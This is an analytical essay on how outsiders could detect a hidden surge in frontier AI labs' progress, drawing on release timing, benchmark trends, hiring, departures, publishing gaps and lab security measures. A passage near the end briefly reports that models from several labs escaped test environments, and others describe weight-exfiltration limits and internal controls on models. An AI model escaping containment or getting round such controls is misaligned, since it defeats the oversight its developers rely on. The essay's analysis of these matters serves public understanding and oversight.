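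Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied this the following month, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not involved any "larger or more expensive model". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took that as a denial that Opus 3.5 had supplied training data. But the denial may not cover the version Patel and colleagues were writing about, which was the improved Sonnet released in October 2024. Amodei dated Sonnet's training to nine to twelve months before he wrote, or roughly January to April 2024, which fits the first version, released that June.

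Amodei also gave a more ordinary reason why a lab might have a large model it doesn't sell. Labs sometimes train larger models that are "not yet ready", or that take more than one attempt. Anthropic's public statements at the time fit either account. Willison (2024) quotes a Bloomberg report from that November, in which a spokesperson said Anthropic had removed Opus 3.5 from its website for marketing reasons. Amodei still planned to release the model but would not give a date.

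Benchmark scores don't settle the dispute. The October version of Sonnet scored 4.3 points more than the June version, about twice the four-month gain expected from the trend for non-reasoning models. But the 90% range for the October score is 130 to 139, so the true gain could be anything from zero to 9 points. Small models also overtake larger ones in the normal course of research. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, less than four months after Opus came out, and Gemini 3.7 Flash may be another example.

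### The pressure to release

A lab that holds a model back loses sales, and its lead may not last. Since January 2026, the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A lab that waits longer than that risks launching a product that anyone can match for little more than the cost of running a downloadable model. Other closed labs could also overtake it. The lab with the top score changed 12 times between March 2023 and November 2026, or about once every four months, according to the visualisation group Globaia.

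Competitive pressure is a good reason to doubt that a lab would keep all its advances to itself. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a lab would keep a large model private and sell a small one distilled from it, because a strong small model can compete. The internal model could therefore be far ahead of the lab's products even if competition keeps those products strong.

### GPT-4.5, a delay without hoarding

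OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. An outsider who watched only the version numbers saw little change for almost two years and could have suspected that OpenAI was hiding a major advance.

In December 2024, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 project, known internally as Orion, was late and facing technical difficulties. According to passages quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each taking months, and had run into new problems both times. It may also have been short of good training data.

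After a failed run delayed the model, OpenAI offered it first to subscribers paying $200 a month. Other users had to wait until the following week because the company did not have enough computing capacity, according to Fortune (2025).

GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, 5 points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. This modest score and the reports of failed runs together make hoarding very unlikely. The score alone wouldn't rule it out, because a model held back long enough would also look dated on release.

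OpenAI's recent flagship models, including o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, all started from the same base model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the report on Claude 3.5 Opus. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from later stages of training, so the delay to Orion did not mean the company had stalled either.

Some unreleased models never become useful. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had scrapped a model called Arrakis by mid-2023 because it failed to meet expectations. An outsider who had heard the name but not the outcome might have counted it as a hidden model for years.

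### Telling the explanations apart

Release dates become more useful when an observer combines them with other evidence.

| Explanation | Typical pattern of launches | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | Few launches, or only small models | Scientific results that no public model can match, and small models that improve unusually fast |
| Failed training run | A long gap, then a modest step | Reports of repeated runs, a switch to other methods, rivals pulling ahead |
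| Safety delay | An announcement well before general release | Published test results and access for selected users, as with Mythos Preview |
| Compute shortage | A launch in stages, highest-paying customers first | Usage limits on older models, and wider access once new chips arrive |
| Faster research | Frequent launches with steps as large as before | A steeper trend over many releases |
| Competition | Launches close to a rival's | No change in the trend |
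| Smaller steps | Frequent launches with small gains | No change in the trend |

A launch date can reflect competition rather than research progress. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Codex. The shared date could be a coincidence, but a lab with a finished model can easily launch a few days early to avoid losing attention to a rival.

### The size of each step

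If a lab releases products on a steady schedule, faster research must lead to bigger improvements between them, unless the lab holds its models back for longer or sells weaker ones. The expected improvement is the rate of progress multiplied by the time between releases. A lab that gains 15 points a year and releases every two months improves its products by 2.5 points each time. If its rate of progress doubles, each improvement grows to 5 points. If it also starts releasing every month, each improvement falls back to 2.5 points, so an observer needs to know both the size of the improvements and the time between releases.

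The size of a single gain between releases is poor evidence for or against a hidden surge. When OpenAI beat its own best score in 2025 and 2026, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 points, although the best score across all labs was rising steadily. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 4.8 points only 12 days after Opus 4.8 came out, because Fable 5 was the general release of a model like Mythos Preview and its June launch included progress from months before. Treating that gain as 12 days of progress would give a misleading rate of about 145 points a year.

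A trend across many models smooths out accidents like this. Epoch AI estimates that the best public score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The estimate depends partly on the method. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and put the slower rate at about 8 points a year and the faster one at about 15.

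Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, then checked which curve best predicted the later data. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, fitted those three best.

The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where labs can train models intensively because they can check answers automatically. A surge in some other ability might barely affect those three measures, and a lab could raise its scores on them without a general surge.

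The choice of index matters for the same reason. Anthropic's version of the index showed more recent acceleration than Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks, while high-end mathematics drives more of Epoch AI's. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding agents are more likely to speed up AI research. But Anthropic decides what goes into its version and when to publish the scores.

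More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a lab's internal model gains 15 points a year and the lab always releases its latest version. If it releases every six months, its best product is on average three months old and trails the internal model by 3.75 points. Releasing every two months reduces the average gap to 1.25 points. In the year the lab switches schedules, its products therefore gain an average of 17.5 points instead of 15, although its research is no faster. Epoch AI guards against this by drawing straight lines between successive record scores, and still finds the acceleration.

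### How long would a doubling take to see?

Suppose a lab releases a model every two months and its rate of progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, which is close to the change METR found in Anthropic's own scores. Each score has a standard error of 3 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 3 points of the true trend. An observer fits a straight line to the scores since the change. For *n* evenly spaced releases, the standard error of the line's slope is:

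(3 ÷ ⅙) × √(12 ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))) points a year

The ⅙ is the interval between releases in years. With five releases, the result is 18 × √(12 ÷ 120), or about 5.7 points a year. The observer wants to detect a difference of 15 points a year, which is 2.6 times as large.

Suppose the observer announces a surge only if the new slope is at least two standard errors above the old rate. If nothing had changed, the observer would still announce a surge by chance about 2% of the time.

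| Releases since the change | Months from first to last | Standard error of the slope | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12.7 points a year | 21% |
| 4 | 6 | 8.0 points a year | 45% |
| 5 | 8 | 5.7 points a year | 74% |
| 6 | 10 | 4.3 points a year | 93% |

An observer would need about five releases, spanning eight months, to see the doubling clearly, and would still miss it about one time in four.

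Most of the assumptions behind this result make the change easier to detect. The result assumes that the observer knows the old rate exactly, that the errors are independent, and that the rate changes suddenly at the first release in the series. If the observer had to estimate the old rate from an equally short series, they would need six releases on the new trend. An observer who doesn't know when the change began might try several starting dates and pick the one with the steepest slope, which would cause more false alarms.

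The 3-point error is slightly pessimistic. Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for a new record model in June 2026 was about 4 points on either side of the trend, which implies a standard error of about 2.4. With a standard error of 2.4, four releases over six months would be enough.

More frequent releases help the observer only a little, because the lab's progress has to build up until it is larger than the error in the scores, and that mostly takes time. With monthly releases, the observer would still need seven releases over six months to detect a surge. Two releases eight months apart would be almost as informative as five over the same period.

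The gap between finishing a model and releasing it delays the evidence further. If a lab holds each model for three months before release, the evidence becomes clear 11 months after the surge begins. By then, the lab has made progress that would have taken 22 months at the old rate. If the gap lengthens, it could hide the surge altogether.

The public scores from the second half of 2026 show how difficult this is. In mid-August, the best score was still Fable 5's 162.5, 2 points below Epoch AI's trend, so an observer might have suspected a slowdown. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November with a score of 174, according to Globaia. That is 6 points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it, and at the upper edge of the 90% prediction range.

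However, those figures come from different versions of the index, and Epoch AI's updates can change earlier scores by a few points. Globaia doesn't say whether progress has sped up or Fable 5.2 was an isolated leap. If a faster trend did begin with Fable 5 in June, there would not be eight months of evidence until February 2027.

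## What do hiring, departures and publishing habits reveal?

If a new model takes over much of a lab's work, the lab may start hiring different kinds of people, and some of its researchers may leave or stop publishing. Job advertisements, professional profiles and papers are public, so an outsider could notice these changes well before a product launch.

### Would a surge mean more staff or fewer?

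Suppose a new model lets each researcher do three times as much work. The lab could then do the same amount of research with a third of its researchers, but since each piece of research costs a third as much, it may want far more. If the amount it wants grows by a factor of 3^*ε*, where *ε* measures how strongly the lab responds to the lower cost, the number of researchers it needs changes by a factor of 3^(*ε* − 1). The lab needs 42% fewer researchers if *ε* is 0.5 and 73% more if *ε* is 1.5.

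A shortage of computing power would keep *ε* low, because extra researchers are of little use if they can't run experiments. Outsiders don't know *ε* for any lab, so neither a hiring freeze nor a hiring spree is by itself good evidence of a surge.

The kind of person a lab hires should be more revealing. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work.

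Anthropic's own staff records show the same shift away from junior technical staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the employees who directed them. About a third of machine-learning managers said in an April survey that they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to Tencent Technology's account of the study.

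These figures are shares of a company that had tripled in size, as Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out, so the declines don't imply cuts. Technical staff also fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce, according to InternetUA, partly because Anthropic was expanding its business teams. If all these changes happened over the same period, a company of 100 people with about 13 junior technical staff would have become one of 300 with about 24. An outsider counting junior engineers would have seen an increase of more than 80%.

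Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing. Anthropic sells the agents it describes in the study, which it published a month before its shares began trading. A famous company can also attract experienced people who would have turned it down two years earlier. Still, the managers' answers are fairly good evidence that AI was doing work junior staff used to do. They are weaker evidence of a surge, because a model can replace a junior engineer without making the next model arrive any sooner.

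### What do vacancies show?

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 5,300 on 30 September 2026 | A reported plan for 8,000 by the end of 2026 |
| Vacancies at the end of March 2026 | 439, up 146 in three months | 656, up 211 in three months |
| Latest count of vacancies | No later figure | 749 on 21 August 2026 |
| Research jobs, as a share of vacancies in early March | 12% | 7% |
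| Sales and related jobs, as a share of vacancies in early March | 31% | 28% |

Anthropic's staff count comes from its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The evidence for OpenAI's plan is weaker because it comes from *OpenAI Doubles Down* on AI Scroll, a small website. Google DeepMind is hard to add to the table. Epoch AI warns in *AI companies* that many OpenAI employees have support jobs whose equivalents at Google may not count as AI staff.

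The March totals come from Veritone, a company that tracks the AI job market. Vacancies at both labs grew by about half in the first quarter of 2026, roughly twice as fast as the average for 50 prominent American startups. Anthropic was cutting back its advertisements for junior staff at the time, but this change would not have been visible in its total number of vacancies.

Few of these jobs were in research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the advertisements by type. Applying their percentages to Veritone's totals gives about 50 research vacancies at each lab. If advertisements come and go independently, a count of 50 will often vary by 14 in either direction, so a drop to 40 would be very weak evidence of a change in hiring.

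Job advertisements are also an unreliable guide to how many people a lab will hire. Denain and Hutcheson note that one listing might lead to ten hires or none. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* found that OpenAI's listing for a researcher in robustness and safety training had been open for 3.2 years. When a listing disappears, an outsider can't tell whether the lab filled the job or gave up on it.

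The content of the advertisements is more useful, particularly when a lab starts something new. Denain and Hutcheson inferred from 15 of them that OpenAI was developing a portable device with a camera. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Ho, 2026) applies the same method to Chinese labs. A lab might similarly reveal a surge by posting a group of advertisements for people to manage thousands of AI researchers, or by withdrawing most research vacancies while it kept hiring salespeople. Outsiders could date such a change using Epoch AI's daily archive of both labs' advertisements, which is listed in its *Leading AI companies*.

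Alarming job descriptions are less informative than they look. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) described Anthropic's search for experts in particular catastrophic harms. A spokesperson said the company regularly hires such people to test models before release, and names the harm so the right candidates apply. A lab would need these experts however quickly its models were improving.

### Fewer data annotators

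Labs pay outside workers, called data annotators, to rate models' answers and write training examples. A lab whose models could set and mark their own training tasks would need far fewer annotators. The most informative cuts would be among experts, such as the mathematicians and doctors who write difficult problems, because labs rely on them when a model can't yet judge its own work.

The cuts so far have had other explanations. TrueUp (2026) lists 1,108 job losses at the annotation company Sama in April 2026, 500 at xAI in September 2025 and 200 at Scale in July 2025. xAI dismissed mostly generalists and said it would hire many more specialists. By March 2026 it was advertising 27 jobs in human data, according to Denain and Hutcheson. Scale made its cuts a month after Meta bought almost half the company, which gave Meta's rivals a reason to take their work elsewhere.

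Even a real fall in demand for experts would be hard to trace to one lab. Annotation companies rarely name their customers, and a lab can move the work in-house or to another supplier. If several unrelated companies cut their experts at once, that would suggest a change across the industry.

### How many departures are normal?

Outsiders need to compare newspaper reports of senior researchers leaving a lab with its normal turnover. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that engineers were increasingly likely to leave OpenAI and DeepMind for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). SignalFire also estimated that 80% of Anthropic's staff and 67% of OpenAI's were still there after two years. That is equivalent to about 11% and 18% leaving each year.

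At OpenAI's rate, a group of 50 safety researchers would lose nine people a year. If each researcher decided independently, about 39% of years would include a month with three or more departures. Real departures are even more likely to cluster, because colleagues leave together to start companies and reorganizations push out whole teams. Three resignations in a month are therefore weak evidence that staff have seen something frightening.

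Short tenure can give a similar false alarm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that Anthropic's employees had a median tenure of about nine months. Growth alone can explain that figure, because a company that triples its headcount steadily over a year and loses nobody has a median tenure of 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or about 7.6 months.

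### Three waves of departures from OpenAI

Dario Amodei, who had led work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, was among the group that left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. *OpenAI人才流失潮在IPO前夕敲响“重大警钟”* (乐天, 2026) attributes the split to disagreement over how quickly to commercialize the technology and how to make it safe. No hidden leap in capability came to light afterwards. OpenAI had already described GPT-3 in a public paper, and it did not launch ChatGPT for another two years.

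Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led its research on controlling future AI systems with him, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model four months later, and the best public scores have risen faster since then. Someone who took the resignations as a sign of a coming jump in capability would have seemed right.

The reasons for leaving don't support that reading very well. Leike complained publicly that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety, which could have been true at any pace of progress. Sutskever founded a competing lab the next month. He would have had less reason to start from nothing if he had thought OpenAI was about to pull permanently ahead.

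The third wave of departures came in 2026. In *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, 龙 relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had reorganized nearly five times that year and lost several people who worked on safety or ethics. Other departures had no obvious connection to research. The chief revenue officer left after less than a year, and two executives stepped back because of illness. Outsiders later learned that OpenAI had strong unreleased models by the autumn, but nothing has linked the departures to those models.

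One reassignment was more informative than the resignations. At the end of July, OpenAI dissolved the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to studying the safety of AI that improves itself and trains other models. A lab is more likely to give a senior person that job if it expects the work to matter soon. But OpenAI could have held that expectation for years before its research sped up.

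A lack of resignations shouldn't reassure outsiders. Mills's sources described employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who feared their companies' unreleased models, but many such people stay, perhaps to influence what happens or because their shares could make them rich. A better warning would be a research group losing people at several times its usual rate for two or three quarters, especially if they left without another job in AI. Their disclosures would matter more than the number of departures.

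### Flyorov and the missing papers

The best-known case of inferring secret research from missing publications concerns the atomic bomb. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously, according to the Nuclear Museum. In 1942, while serving in the army, Flyorov looked through recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes.

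Flyorov was right, and the lack of new fission papers was good evidence. Fission was one of the most exciting subjects in physics, many groups had been publishing on it, and they had little commercial reason to stop. Flyorov also knew the field well enough to notice that the papers were missing.

JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a claim that one clue was the lack of any American response to the Soviet discovery. But the blog suggests that Americans may instead have ignored the discovery because the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany.

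The Soviet government also had evidence besides Flyorov's letter. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* says that reports of British and American atomic research reached Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, during 1941, but that he suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* credits secret reports with turning the Kremlin's attention to the bomb. An archive's introduction to a later letter by Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, credits both the spies and the scientists.

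The timing is another reason for caution. American physicists began holding back fission papers in 1940, mainly because they feared that Germany would use them. The Manhattan Project did not start until 1942. A reader who noticed the missing papers immediately would have been right that fission had military importance, but about two years early in concluding that the United States had a large bomb program.

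### Why silence from an AI lab is different

AI labs had become secretive long before anyone measured a surge. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size and training method, and the company cited competition as well as safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could delay "strategic" ones on generative AI by six months. Anthropic's scores did not depart from their steady trend until April 2026.

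A likelihood ratio measures how much evidence secrecy provides. Suppose that in 1942 fission papers had a 90% chance of disappearing from journals if a bomb programme existed and a 5% chance if it did not. The ratio is 18, which would raise an initial 10% belief in a programme to 67%. Now suppose that a lab in a surge has a 95% chance of keeping its best training methods secret, and any other lab has a 90% chance. The ratio is about 1.06, which would raise a 10% belief in a surge to only 10.5%.

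Spending gives a better idea than paper counts of how much research a lab keeps hidden. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work that outsiders never saw. Its published output jumped in October 2026 with 722 mathematics manuscripts, but those papers did not explain how OpenAI had trained the model that wrote them.

### Which silences would still be informative?

A halt in publishing would stand out more if it affected one topic while the same lab kept publishing on others. A general publication ban would affect every topic, so the ones that continue serve as a comparison. The topic would also need a steady flow of papers beforehand. A group that publishes six papers a year at random times will go six months without one about 5% of the time, so an observer who follows 40 such groups should expect about two of them to publish nothing in any half-year by chance.

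Anyone watching for cryptography to disappear from Anthropic's publications would have missed its most sensitive cryptography findings of 2026. Anthropic withheld those findings but kept publishing on cryptography, in July and again in November. To notice the omission, an observer would have had to guess which algorithms Anthropic had stopped writing about, and it had published too little on any of them for a gap to mean much.

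It can be a clearer sign when a named group stops publishing, particularly if its members also stop giving talks and updating public code. The observer should first check for ordinary reasons, such as a promotion or a new employer. A six-month embargo like DeepMind's would delay the sign further, because papers the group had already finished would keep appearing for half a year after it moved to secret work.

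It would be even stronger evidence if researchers who used to publish separately all moved to the same undisclosed project. One person's move is poor evidence because it may just precede a departure. At OpenAI in 2026, several executives moved to new or vaguely defined posts and then left. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, moved to "special projects" in April and had left by August. Frequent reorganizations also move whole teams at once, so an observer would want to see specialists from several fields, such as chip design, training and AI agents, stop appearing in public work at the same time while still employed at the lab.

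## Does tighter security mean a lab has something new to protect?

A lab with a secret project has to do more than withhold papers to protect it from theft. It may lock part of a building, disconnect computers from the internet or tell only a few employees what the project is.

A big advance gives a lab a good reason to tighten its security. Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a model's weights as a large file that a thief could use without paying to train the model. A thief might also want the lab's research methods, some of which can be explained in a short conversation. Both the weights and the methods become more valuable when research speeds up.

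Aschenbrenner mainly complained that the labs' security was terrible. He wrote that thousands of people knew the most important secrets, that labs did almost no background checks, and that a spy could learn things by looking through office windows. A lab in that position has years of overdue work, and would tighten its security even if its models were improving at the usual pace.

| Measure | How outsiders usually learn of it | What else could explain it |
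|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized projects | Staff talk to reporters | An unannounced product, ordinary trade secrets |
| Isolated computers | Staff accounts, the lab's own security reports | Hacking attempts, models that escape from tests |
| Staff vetting | Job advertisements, applicants | Government contracts, an earlier theft |
| Security hiring | Announcements, professional profiles | Growth of the company, preparation for a share sale |
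| Restricted buildings | Visitors, staff accounts | Threats against employees |
| Work with intelligence agencies | Board appointments, official statements | Military customers, government orders |

### When a rule links security to capability

A security measure is easier to interpret if the lab has said in advance what would trigger it, as Anthropic did in its Responsible Scaling Policy. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarizes the October 2024 version. That version required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, such as helping to develop biological weapons or doing AI research autonomously. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 security defends against opportunistic thieves, and ASL-3 security defends against sophisticated attackers other than governments.

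Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that it had activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorize any access to the weights.

Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy them in 27 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, the theft would take more than 18 days, giving security staff much longer to notice. Outsiders can't see such a limit, and know of this one only because Anthropic described it.

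Because the rule was published, outsiders could infer the model's abilities from its security level, but only roughly. The policy required ASL-3 if a model reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic could not establish that it was well below one. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and said it might remove them if it did not. So outsiders learned that Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached a dangerous level of capability.

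Outside observers learned very little about the pace of research from Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. The protections concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's capability scores stayed on their steady trend until April 2026, so treating ASL-3 as a sign of a surge would have raised a false alarm.

A lab that improves at a constant rate will still cross one threshold after another. Caution can lead it to activate a new security level just as early as a surge would. Suppose a lab is 15 points below a threshold. If it gains 30 points a year and activates the new level at the threshold, it will do so in six months. If it gains 15 points a year but activates the level 7.5 points early, that will also take six months.

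*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic began preparing before any of its models needed ASL-3, because it expected that one soon might. It had mentioned this possibility in February, when it launched its previous model. Outsiders had only hours of notice about Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post written that day, says TIME published the news before the launch and then temporarily removed it.

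### A looser link since 2026

The most relevant threshold for a surge is the one for AI research. In early 2025, Anthropic split it into two levels, each with its own required safeguards. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research jobs, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Activating the upper level's safeguards would have been close to publicly announcing a surge.

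Anthropic has since loosened the link between capability thresholds and security levels. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the thresholds in a table of industry-wide recommendations, next to the measures Anthropic itself plans to take. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary, one reason was that Anthropic might not be able to meet the higher levels alone. The research organization RAND had concluded that robust protection against governments was "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Under the current policy, a model could cross the AI research threshold without Anthropic activating a named security level on a known date.

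Changes to the policy can be informative. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July, each with a copy that marks the changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes sections on an updated threshold for automating AI research and on its coverage of unreleased models. A lab may rewrite a threshold because a model is approaching it and the old wording no longer fits, or because the lab wants to avoid triggering the safeguards. In either case, the threshold has probably started to matter. But a lab may also just be tidying up its policy.

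### OpenAI's information tents

OpenAI's security measures are harder to interpret because no published rule explained them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites a July 2025 Financial Times report that the company had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. The Decoder reported that employees could work only on projects they were specifically cleared for, a system known as "information tenting", and that internal systems stayed offline unless someone approved a connection. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* also mentions fingerprint scans for parts of the offices. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI had also hired Palantir's former security chief and put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the NSA, on its board.

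The press reports linked the crackdown to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, in this case training its model on answers from OpenAI's models. A competitor can do that through an ordinary customer account, and fingerprint scanners won't stop it. Distillation would explain tighter checks on customers better than it explains limits on what OpenAI's own staff can share with each other.

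Concern about espionage fits the measures better, since a spy needs access to people, buildings or internal computers. It also fits the timing. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says that OpenAI began strengthening its security in 2024 and sped up this work after DeepSeek's release. OpenAI denied that it was responding to competition, according to Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025).

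Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was also protecting something new. *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the company restricted information about o1 to designated team members while developing the model. The faster trend in public scores began with o1, so the secrecy did accompany an unusually important advance.

These reports appeared ten months after o1's first release, so outsiders could not have used them to spot that signal at the time. The signal also gets weaker as the practice spreads. A project is probably special if it is the only one a lab puts in a tent, but outsiders can learn very little from a new tent when every sensitive project gets one.

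Governments can also force a lab to restrict access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security but did not define its concerns, so outsiders could not tell what had prompted the order.

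### A training run that waited for better security

In November 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The statement gave outsiders evidence about a model that might not exist yet.

Amodei (2026) gave more details six days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called the model Anthropic's "next" one rather than a "recent" one, but was almost certainly describing the same delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had put off pre-training by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier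 Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved the start from November to January and is reassigning more than 100 technical employees from frontier research to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continue.

The delay suggests that Anthropic expected the next model to need better protection than it could provide in November. It is more convincing than a statement of concern because Anthropic gave up time and staff for it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 100 employees would be about 3% of Anthropic's technical staff, and a larger share of the teams they left.

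Anyone watching only public scores could easily miss the delay. At 28.8 points a year, the lower of the two estimates of Anthropic's faster pace, six weeks of progress is about 3.3 points, which is roughly the error in a single score.

Anthropic had other reasons to be careful. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) notes that models from several labs, including Anthropic, had escaped from test environments over the summer. In *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, Kovacs (2026) describes the company's response in September. Amodei said the delay was not a reaction to any specific incident, but several incidents together can raise a company's standards.

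The delay also supported the legislation he was proposing in the same essay. A lab short of chips or data in November could have presented an unavoidable wait as caution, although the staff transfers make that less likely.

The delay is fairly good evidence that Anthropic expected a strong model, but weaker evidence of a surge, because a lab whose progress hasn't sped up will also eventually build a model that needs better security than the last. The delay would be stronger evidence of a surge if Anthropic had been responding to faster progress than it had planned for, but Amodei described it only as a way to meet a higher standard.

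Outsiders could interpret such delays more easily if a law required them. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei proposing to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". His proposal would restore the link between security and capability that Anthropic loosened in its own policy, and extend it to other labs.

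### Before training or after testing?

Johnson presents the delay as a pause in releasing Anthropic's latest model, but Amodei described three separate decisions. Anthropic postponed training its next model. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse. It also limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

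A lab that tightens security before training a model is acting on a forecast of the model's capability. This can be an early sign of a surge, but the model may turn out weaker than expected. Limits on internal use apply to a model that already exists and may reflect what testers have seen it do, so they are better evidence of capability, but they come later. Amodei's account of these limits, as Johnson quotes it, gives no date.

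How quickly a lab can put a security measure in place also helps to date the decision behind it. Situational Awareness estimates that the infrastructure to protect weights from governments probably takes many years to develop, so an isolated data centre that opens this year may reflect a forecast from several years ago. A lab can withdraw employees' access to a project in an afternoon, so a sudden, badly organized restriction is more likely to be a response to something recent. OpenAI's early restrictions of this kind, known as tents, were crude. Maginative reports that one person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing". But a fear of spies could have caused that kind of haste as easily as a surprising test result.

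Protection against theft is weaker evidence of a new capability than controls on the model itself, such as software that blocks its actions during internal use. Any successful lab needs protection from thieves, while the need for controls depends more directly on what the model can do. Even so, a careless model may need them as much as a very capable one.

According to Rojas, Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research. If Anthropic announced the start of each period, the public would learn of a new model before Anthropic could use it to help build the next one.

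### Security also hides the evidence

A lockdown may make a surge more likely in an observer's eyes, but it also makes a surge harder to detect, because fewer people know enough to leak it. Suppose 500 employees know about a surge, and each has a 0.2% chance of telling a reporter in any month. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak in six months is:

1 − 0.998^(500 × 6) ≈ 99.8%

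If the lab restricts the secret to 40 people, the chance of a leak within six months falls to 38%. Situational Awareness guesses that only dozens of people need to know the details of a given breakthrough.

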